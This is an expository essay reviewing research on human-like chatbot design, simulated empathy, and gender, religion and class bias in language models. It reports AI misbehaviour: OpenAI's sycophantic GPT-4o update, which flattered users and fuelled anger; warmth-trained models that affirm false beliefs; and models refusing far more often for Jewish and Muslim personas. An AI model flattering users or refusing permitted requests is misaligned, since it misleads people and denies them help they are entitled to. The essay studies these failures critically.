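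They illustrate the approach with a user who asks a chatbot whether it loves the feeling of sun on its skin. In the original reply, the chatbot already denies having a body or emotions, but it does so in the first person ("I don't have a physical form") and adds that it understands that many people enjoy the sensation. The main changes in the rewritten reply are to replace "I" with "generative language models" and "I understand" with a statement that the data used to develop the model suggests people enjoy the sun.

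The rewrite removes the odd effect of a speaker denying that it is anyone, but a statement about language models in general is a less direct answer to a question about this one. The phrase about data also suggests that someone has checked the evidence, when the model has only produced a likely sentence. The paper uses the example as an illustration and doesn't test whether such replies change what users believe.

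Expressing doubt without sounding human is a harder problem. People overestimate how often chatbots are right, so researchers have trained systems to add phrases such as "I'm not sure but...". These phrases may reduce misplaced trust, but they also make the system sound more like a hesitant person. *Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) reports the same tension. Some of the crowd workers asked to make chatbot output seem less human added uncertainty and others removed it, often to make the text more accurate. Much of the dilemma comes from the wording. "Historians disagree about the date" is as clear a warning as "I'm not sure", but doesn't suggest a hesitant speaker. Such wording works when the evidence is uncertain, but is harder to find when the model itself is unreliable.

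The advice about describing systems has some later support. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that how a model is described to people changes which mental capacities they think it has.

The same passage of *Mirages* says public confusion extends to adults. It describes some, including journalists, policymakers and business people, as convinced of "humanity's imminent enslavement" to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and neglecting harms that already exist. Others, it adds, wrongly expect superhuman solutions to the world's problems. Seekins quoted this remark in the opening paragraph of *'Mirages of humanity'*, a summary for a policy journal.

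This was a fair description of some newspaper coverage in 2023, but it is a weak answer to the concern about superintelligence. The usual argument for taking that concern seriously is about what a very capable system might do if its goals differ from people's, and the system need not be conscious or resemble a person. By 2026 the people making that argument include safety researchers at the leading AI companies, who know how the models work. People can also take both dangers seriously, since a chatbot can mislead lonely users today while its successors pose different risks.

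### What experiments on human-like design have found

*Mirages* claims that people trust a system more as it becomes more human-like, whether or not the trust is warranted. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) tested this on 2,400 people in six countries. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI, and every version of the chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some versions had a human name, an informal tone and varying reply speeds. Some showed warmth and empathy and asked friendly follow-up questions. Others had both sets of features or neither.

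The combined version scored 0.39 points higher for human-likeness on a five-point scale than the plainest one, and people sent it more messages. Average trust did not change. In a game with real incentives, participants entrusted almost the same share of their 100 points to the most and least human-like versions. The combined version raised self-reported trust in Brazil, while in Japan the version with the human name and informal tone, but without the extra warmth, lowered it. These national differences are tentative because only about 100 people used each version in each country.

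The result is evidence against a general rule that human-likeness produces trust. It does not settle the cases that most worried Abercrombie and colleagues, because the chats were short, typed and about everyday subjects such as food. Someone might also risk a few points on a chatbot without believing its medical advice, or the reverse. The researchers did the work at Google, which has a commercial interest in human-like chatbots.

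Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, varied a chatbot's traits separately. Their 115 participants, mostly students, each had 18 exchanges with it and gave ratings on seven-point scales. Raising warmth from minimal to maximal increased human-likeness by 1.3 points and trust by 0.6. Doing the same with competence increased trust by 2.3 points but had no clear effect on human-likeness. Participants trusted the chatbot more and found it more useful when it showed that it understood the user's feelings, but not when it appeared to share them. Together, the two studies suggest that people trust a chatbot mainly because it seems able, and that friendliness adds a little at most.

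Two studies show why companies want human-like chatbots. Participants in Kadambi and colleagues' study felt closer to warm chatbots and found them more useful. In a survey of 1,100 people in ten countries, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that 76% would prefer a chatbot more human-like than the one they had just used.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) tested whether a companion chatbot affects people's social health. They randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Replika neither improved nor damaged users' social health overall. Users who anthropomorphised it more reported a larger effect on their relationships, but the scale counted both helpful and harmful effects. The study also did not randomly assign how much people anthropomorphised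 Replika, so those who did so more may have differed from the start, for example in how much they wanted company.

Laws have so far dealt most directly with deception. California's 2018 bot law, which *Mirages* cites, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence an election. A companion chatbot that identifies itself as software can comply, however affectionate its messages are. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, also requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

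Telling people that a chatbot is an AI has limited effect on how they see it. Participants in the ten-country survey knew they were talking to an AI, and the researchers had instructed it not to claim human characteristics. Even so, 68% found it human-like and 75% rated it as conscious. The 75% figure probably overstates what people believe, because when the researchers asked an open question about what made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, while far more mentioned the flow of the conversation.

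### The case against empathetic chatbots

*Mirages* lists simulated empathy as one cue among many. In *Computer says "No"* (2022), Alba Curry, a philosopher at the University of Leeds, and Amanda Cercas Curry oppose it outright, concluding that "emotional regulation has no place in conversational AI". They criticize research that uses empathy to keep users engaged, for instance by building chatbots that ask questions designed to increase pride or calm anger.

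Curry and Cercas Curry argue that empathy requires recognising another person's emotion and sharing it. A chatbot can do neither, they say, so its sympathy is a performance that makes users feel validated without any real basis.

They then argue that painful emotions can be useful. Suppose a boss denies a woman a deserved promotion because of her gender, and a colleague is angry about it. From her anger, the colleague learns that she values fairness, other people learn how she sees the decision, and onlookers can learn what the workplace tolerates. The anger also moves her to write a letter of complaint or go to the personnel department. If a chatbot calms her down, she may feel better while the injustice remains.

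Some anger does deserve calming, so someone has to judge which. Curry and Cercas Curry give four standards, which apply to the promotion as follows:

- **Fit:** the anger fits if the boss really did discriminate.
- **Reasons:** the colleague needs good evidence. Anger based on a baseless rumour is unreasonable, even if the rumour happens to be true.
- **Prudence:** justified anger can still be unwise to show, for example if shouting at the boss would cost her the job.
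- **Morality:** some emotions are objectionable in themselves. Anger at discrimination is not, but delight in the boss's later illness might be.

The standards can conflict, and pleasant emotions can fail them too. An uncle's pride in his nephew's maths results is misplaced if the nephew cheated. Friends also take character into account, so they may encourage anger in someone who rarely stands up for herself and discourage pride in someone arrogant. To do the same, a chatbot would have to know the user well and apply some view of good character.

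Finally, Curry and Cercas Curry argue that it is unclear who would be responsible if a chatbot talked the colleague out of a justified complaint. A friend who did this would be answerable for it, but a chatbot cannot be held responsible in the same way.

They concede in their limitations section that validating emotions may be helpful, or even necessary, in psychotherapy and educational chatbots. This concession is large because a mistake about a patient's feelings can do more damage than a mistake in small talk. It makes most sense if their real objection is to soothing people to keep them engaged. Therapists and teachers can judge whether comfort serves treatment or learning, which are different aims from a company's wish for longer conversations.

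The claim that chatbots cannot identify emotions now looks too strong. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, added statements of feeling to factual questions. Models they had trained to be warm became significantly less reliable, relative to the originals, when the user expressed sadness, but not anger or happiness, so the models did distinguish between emotions. Recognizing a stated feeling is easy, however, and does not show that a model can detect grief behind a cheerful message. High ratings for chatbot empathy, such as those Kadambi and colleagues cite from comparisons with doctors, do not show this either, since people can feel understood by someone who has misunderstood them.

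Most of the argument holds without that claim. Curry and Cercas Curry grant accurate identification for the sake of argument and say the ethical problem remains. Anger at the promotion is just as useful if the chatbot labels it correctly, and a correct label does not reveal whether the boss discriminated. The claim that chatbots do not share emotions also holds, but it matters less to the argument, because a doctor can judge whether a patient's fear is reasonable without feeling afraid. What matters is whether the system can make that judgement.

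This conclusion goes further than the premises. A human friend also hears only one side and sometimes gets it wrong. If a model could weigh the evidence about the promotion as well as a sensible friend, the only remaining objection would concern responsibility, which a company can take for its product. A flat reply to an angry or grieving user isn't neutral either, because it may suggest that the feeling doesn't matter. The better lesson for designers is that a chatbot should not steer a user's emotion before it knows the cause. In the promotion case, it could acknowledge the anger, ask what happened and explain how to complain.

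Indiscriminate warmth can be dangerous. *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth* (Bhat and Long, 2025) examined ten prompted interactions with each of six chatbots and found that Character.AI and Replika sometimes answered violent thoughts with supportive language. One researcher ran and analysed the conversations, so the audit shows that this can happen but not how often.

### Satisfied users and agreeable chatbots

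In 2018, Cercas Curry and Rieser ended their study of sexual harassment with a warning that judging chatbots by customer satisfaction could create an echo chamber if the systems learned to agree with users "regardless of what is factually or morally right". Researchers now call this kind of agreement sycophancy.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that behaved much as they had feared. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI released it. The company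 began to withdraw it three days later.

The episode supports the 2018 warning, although ratings were only one of several changes. It also fits the argument about emotions, although Curry and Cercas Curry had worried mostly about chatbots calming anger rather than increasing it. OpenAI accepted that it was responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly. In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help, but a user can stay satisfied for a long time with a chatbot that agrees with everything.

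Ibrahim and colleagues showed that sycophancy can also arise without any user ratings. They rewrote the chatbot's replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content, then trained five models on the result. The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average across questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. This is less than the 10 to 30 points in the study's abstract. The gap grew to 11 points when users stated a false belief, and to 12.1 when they also expressed an emotion. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), which presents the published version of the study, includes an example of a warm model entertaining the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack.

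The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, so a developer who relied on those tests could miss the problem. To check whether any extra training would have had the same effect, Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, which suggests that the warmth caused the problem.

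## Bias in language models: gender, religion and social class

A chatbot can adapt to a user's feelings only if it can identify them, which is the task of emotion analysis, a branch of NLP. *Emotion Analysis in NLP* (Plaza-del-Arco, Curry and colleagues, 2024), which Cercas Curry co-authored, reviewed 154 papers on the subject from 2014 to 2022. It found that researchers used "emotion recognition", "detection", "classification" and "prediction" interchangeably, even though forecasting that a customer will become frustrated differs from labelling a complaint the customer has already written.

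Most datasets, whatever their purpose, sorted text into psychologist Paul Ekman's six basic emotions (anger, fear, sadness, joy, disgust and surprise). That scheme classes both guilt and loneliness as sadness, which is too crude for a mental health service. Researchers had also largely ignored philosophy and newer psychology, such as evidence that emotions have no fixed bodily signatures. Few papers recorded who had written or labelled the text, although age, gender and culture affect how people express and interpret emotions.

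The review recommends clearer terms, labels that suit each application, and more exchange with other disciplines. It also proposes collecting demographic information about writers and annotators, and suggests that giving this information to models could help them tailor their judgements. But in experiments by much the same group, language models given a person's gender or religion often relied on stereotypes.

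### Anger for men, sadness for women

For *Angry Men, Sad Women* (2024), Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues used ISEAR, a survey in which about 3,000 people from 37 countries described occasions when they had felt anger, disgust, fear, guilt, joy, sadness or shame. Removing invalid entries left 7,586 events. The researchers tested five models: three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, Mistral's Mistral-7B and OpenAI's GPT-4.

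One woman had written "When I had a serious argument with a dear person" and reported feeling anger. The researchers told each model to take the role of a woman, gave it the event without her emotion label, and asked for the main emotion she would feel. They then did the same with the role of a man. They worded the role instruction in three ways, so each event produced 30 answers (two genders, three wordings and five models), for a total of 227,580 across all events.

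In a further run, they asked for a short explanation. For the argument, Llama2-7b attributed sadness to the woman, because the relationship might have suffered, and anger to the man, because his "natural instinct" would be to defend himself. The real woman had reported anger.

After the researchers dropped answers longer than one word, 212,936 remained. The totals for six of the most common emotions were:

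| Emotion | Answers for men | Answers for women |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anger | 13,173 | 7,042 |
| Frustration | 9,419 | 5,990 |
| Pride | 3,275 | 1,392 |
| Sadness | 6,886 | 10,635 |
| Fear | 10,604 | 12,589 |
| Joy | 4,415 | 6,520 |

All five models named anger more often for men and sadness more often for women. Llama2-70b named anger for men five times as often as for women (3,270 against 645), while Mistral-7B did so only 19% more often. Each of the six emotions in the paper's table was linked more often to the same gender in all five models. The paper reports that the direction never changed between models, but Llama2-7b named shame more often for women, while the other four named it more often for men.

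Different answers might be justified if men and women really felt differently about such events. To check, the researchers restricted Llama2-13b to the seven ISEAR emotions and compared its answers with the respondents' own labels. For men, anger had a recall of 0.93 and a precision of 0.51, so the model identified nearly all the events that respondents had labelled as anger, but about half of the events it labelled as anger were something else. For women, recall was only 0.49 and precision was 0.81, so the model missed about half of the events labelled as anger.

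Dividing recall by precision makes the pattern easier to see. Both have the number of correct answers on top, so it cancels out:

$$\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}} = \frac{\text{times the model used the label}}{\text{times the respondents used the label}}$$

When Llama2-13b played a man, it used anger 1.8 times as often as the respondents did, and when it played a woman, 0.6 times as often. For sadness, the ratios were 1.0 for men and 2.1 for women. A model that followed the respondents' reports would have ratios of about 1.

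Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that the associations come from stereotypes and do not match men's and women's lived experience. The check supports the narrower conclusion that gender overrode the event descriptions in the model's predictions. ISEAR's organisers asked for events for each emotion, so the survey contains almost equal numbers of angry, sad and joyful ones. Its labels show how people felt about particular events, but not how often men and women get angry in daily life. Even if men did get angry more often, a model that had learned this would attribute anger to them too often on these events.

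Either way, the result is wrong for a woman describing her own argument. The mistake could harm her if anger moves people to complain about unfair treatment, which is a premise of the case against empathetic chatbots.

### The effect of the prompt

The instructions may have encouraged the stereotypes. One wording required the model to answer "in strict accordance with the nature of this identity", and in another it was "critical" to stay true to the role's characteristics. When the role is just "a man", gender is its only characteristic, so a model that ignored it would arguably be disobeying. The study did not include a run without a role, which would have shown how far each gendered answer departed from the model's usual one.

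Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, tested how much the wording of a persona prompt matters. They had five open models write self-descriptions for 15 combinations of ethnicity and gender. Some prompts stated the identity outright ("You are a Hispanic woman"), some implied it with a title and surname, and others presented it as an interviewer's question and the person's answer. They then counted words that were unusually common for one group, such as "resilience" for Black personas. Surname and interview prompts produced the fewest such words in all five models.

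In the most extreme result, the model OLMo-2-32B wrote 98.8% of its self-descriptions in another language when prompted in English to "think of" a Hispanic person, but none when the prompt used a surname instead.

A surname may reduce stereotyping only because it is a weaker clue to identity. The interview prompt states the identity as openly as the direct instruction does, so it is better evidence that some of the stereotyping comes from how researchers ask. Lutz and colleagues did not test emotions, so their results do not show how much of the difference in anger and sadness would remain with an interview prompt.

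Models also link gender with traits without being asked to play a role. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) examines how traits in a story shift its balance of male and female characters. For 19 of 24 traits, most models followed the stereotypes described in psychology. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) similarly reports that Llama-3.3 wrote persuasive messages about climate policy in a more caring and sorrowful tone for women than for men.

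Gender can affect a model's accuracy even when the model isn't given the writer's gender. Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, used 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a platform where people tag their posts with their mood. Every type of tool they tried, from word lists to language models, made more mistakes on men's posts. The gap was largest for posts tagged excited, furious or lonely.

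Human readers also misjudged men's emotions more often than women's. On a separate set of 1,001 event descriptions, they chose the wrong emotion 27.8% of the time for men and 23.6% for women. Men may express some feelings less clearly in writing, or readers may be worse at recognising how men express them. Either way, hiding a user's gender from a chatbot would not guarantee equally good answers.

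### Later models

The models in *Angry Men, Sad Women* are now several generations old. Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025), in *From Anger to Joy*, repeated the task on ISEAR with four small models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama3.2-3B, and gave each role a nationality as well as a gender. These models still chose anger more often for men, and sadness and fear more often for women. They chose joy about equally for both, whereas the models in the 2024 study had chosen it more often for women.

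The accuracy figures in the same study need checking. Adding "female" to the nationality raised accuracy on fear by exactly 0.05 in all 16 countries, and adding "male" lowered it by exactly 0.01. Results for events from different people in different countries would normally vary more.

Other tests have had mixed results. *AI Will Always Love You* (2025) found that models playing romantic partners responded to abuse with anger more often in male roles than in female or neutral ones. But *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant gender difference in how a later version of Mistral-7B labelled anger, sadness or fear under a plain prompt. Mistral-7B had also shown the smallest differences in 2024, so this result may be specific to that model rather than a sign of general progress. Smirnov and colleagues left out large commercial models to protect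 users' privacy, so these gender studies don't show how the leading models of late 2026 behave.

Nationality causes similar errors. *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* (2026) tested six models on ISEAR events with 15 nationalities. For events from China, the models confused shame with guilt and played down anger.

### Religion

In *Divine LLaMAs*, Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to religion. They used 19 personas: devout, practising and cultural versions of a Jew, Catholic, Protestant, Muslim, Buddhist and Hindu, plus a non-religious person. "Cultural" meant identifying with a religion's heritage without practising it. Using three wordings, they collected about three million answers on the 7,586 events from seven models.

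All seven models tended to attribute compassion to Buddhists. Llama2-7b did so in about 55% of its answers for cultural Buddhists, whatever the event. It attributed shame to devout Jews in 42% of its answers but to devout Catholics in only 11%, and was more likely to attribute sorrow to the Catholics. For Hindus, Llama 2 models often answered with *ahimsa* (non-violence) or *dharma* (the principles of a good life), which are not emotions. Llama 3 models instead used *krodha*, a Sanskrit word for wrath. Llama3-8b frequently attributed *kvetch*, a Yiddish word for complaining, to Jews and *khushu*, or humility before God, to Muslims. GPT-4o showed only small differences between religions, apart from compassion for Buddhists.

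Stereotyping is harder to establish for religion than for gender, because religions do tell their followers which emotions to cultivate. Buddhism, for example, teaches compassion. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues reply that a model that understood Buddhism would also mention love, joy and equanimity, which the tradition values equally, and that Hinduism discourages *krodha* (anger). These are good reasons to think the models were stereotyping. However, the paper does not compare the models' answers with the emotions that respondents of each religion reported, although ISEAR recorded their religion. That comparison would have shown whether the answers were wrong about actual believers, though a survey respondent who merely ticked "Buddhist" is not quite equivalent to a devout persona.

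The models also refused to answer for some personas much more than for others:

| Model | Jewish personas | Muslim personas |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama2-13b | 55.61% | 31.75% |
| Llama3-8b | 7.70% | 7.39% |
| Llama3-70b | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% |

The Llama 2 rates were between 6% and 9% for Catholics, Protestants and Hindus, and almost zero for non-religious people. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues describe Judaism and Islam as "stigmatized" and suggest that the models may have learned negative associations from their training data.

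The later models make it less likely that the refusals came from hostile text about Jews and Muslims. Such text should cause refusals in most models trained on large amounts of web text, yet they nearly vanish in Llama3-70b and GPT-4o. Llama 2's own 70b model also rarely refused. Overcautious safety training fits the pattern better, with some models that were taught to avoid antisemitism and Islamophobia then avoiding any question that mentions Jews or Muslims. The paper calls the refusals "exaggerated safety". A Jewish user who asked Llama2-13b for help would still have received worse service, but the refusal is poor evidence that the model associated Judaism with anything bad.

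A low refusal rate does not show that a model is free of bias either. Llama3-70b and GPT-4o answered almost every question, and both still stereotyped Buddhists. The meaning of a refusal also depends on the request. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B for harmful text, such as an essay arguing that a group should not hold important jobs. Among religions, the models refused most often when the target was Jewish and least often when it was Taoist. Because refusing such a request protects the targeted group, Taoists received the least protection.

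Removing open prejudice from a model can leave subtler forms in place. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) describes Hemmatian and Varshney's earlier finding that models still showed bias in response to common Muslim names after developers had corrected the models' explicit answers. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) lists studies from 2020 to 2025 that found models linking Islam with violence. These findings are much stronger evidence of stigma than the refusals in *Divine LLaMAs*.

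### Social class

NLP researchers have paid far less attention to class than to gender. Cercas Curry, Talat and Hovy (2024), in *Impoverished Language Technology*, searched the titles and abstracts in the ACL Anthology for terms such as "social class", "income" and "caste". They found 78 papers, but only about 20 dealt meaningfully with social class. Most of those relied on one or two indicators, usually income or education, and one used restaurant prices.

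Class is harder to record than age because it combines money, education, occupation and social standing, and many people dislike questions about their salary. Cercas Curry and her co-authors recommend that researchers collect several of these measures where possible, and otherwise use at least the MacArthur scale, on which people place themselves on a ten-step social ladder.

*Classist Tools* (Cercas Curry, Talat and colleagues, 2024) tests whether class affects how well language software works, using 95,000 lines from 19 film and television productions, including *The Wire*, *Trainspotting* and *The Crown*. Fictional characters have no privacy to protect, and writers often make the characters' class obvious. Three annotators who knew the productions assigned each one a class, and agreed on every label. The researchers could not reliably match lines to speakers, so they gave every character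 in a production the same label.

They tested speech recognition, language modelling and grammar correction. Three speech recognisers made fewer mistakes on American shows with higher-class or white characters. For language modelling, the researchers used perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of words or word pieces, and $p_i$ is the probability the model assigned to each one given those before it. If every probability were 1 in 100, perplexity would be 100. For grammar, they measured how much an automatic corrector changed each line, assuming that more changes meant the program rated the line as less correct. The table gives one model's results for each task.

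| Class of show | Perplexity (Mistral-7B) | Change to each line (T5 corrector) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lower | 294.6 | 2.46 |
| Lower and middle | 442.8 | 2.59 |
| Middle | 252.7 | 2.07 |
| Middle and upper | 241.9 | 2.87 |
| Upper | 288.3 | 1.12 |

Perplexity does not rise consistently as class falls, although Cercas Curry and colleagues conclude that lower class leads to higher perplexity. Upper-class and lower-class shows differ by only about 2%, and among white American characters, the upper-class ones had the higher perplexity, at 302 compared with 275. The grammar results favour upper-class speech more clearly, as all four correctors changed it least, but the middle categories follow no consistent order.

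The larger problem is that only a few scripts represent each class. All the upper-class American lines came from one comedy, *Arrested Development*. The "lower and middle" group consisted of *The Wire*, *Breaking Bad* and a season of *Fargo*, all crime dramas, so its high perplexity may come from drug slang and police talk. Significance tests do not solve this, because thousands of lines by the same writers are still one sample of how a class speaks. Scripts also contain stereotypes. Cercas Curry and colleagues note that most of the shows about Black Americans in their initial list revolved around the drug trade.

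They defend the data by citing linguists who have found television dialogue similar to real conversation, and praise for the authenticity of *The Wire*. That makes the study a reasonable first look, but the size of any effect on real speakers is unknown. Its examples are more persuasive than its averages. One corrector changed a Scottish character's statement about addiction, "I'm off the skag" (heroin), to the unrelated "I'm off the grid".

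In *The AI Gap* (2025), Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy moved from studying fictional characters to studying real users. They surveyed 1,000 native English speakers in Britain and the United States, who placed themselves on the MacArthur scale and supplied 6,482 prompts they had previously sent to chatbots. Cercas Curry, by then at CENTAI, was joint first author with Elisa Bassignana.

People near the top of the social ladder used chatbots more often, and more for work, coding and data analysis. Those near the bottom used them more for brainstorming, general knowledge and casual conversation. Their concerns also differed. For example, one lower-class participant asked how to reduce debt, while an upper-class participant asked how long to invest.

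Upper-class prompts averaged 18.4 words, compared with 27.0 for lower-class prompts, and were slightly more abstract. Expressions such as "hello" and "thank you" appeared in 6.3% of lower-class prompts and 4.3% of upper-class ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The paper's abstract nevertheless presents them as evidence that lower-class users anthropomorphise chatbots more. Even a significant difference would be weak evidence of this, since people can say thank you out of habit.

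The survey shows unequal use, which could widen inequalities if chatbots help people get ahead at work. It does not show that chatbots give lower-class users worse answers. A longer prompt might even help by supplying more detail. Bassignana and colleagues knew of no benchmark in 2025 that measured how class differences affect the performance of language software. Researchers could build one by writing the same request in each group's style and comparing the answers.
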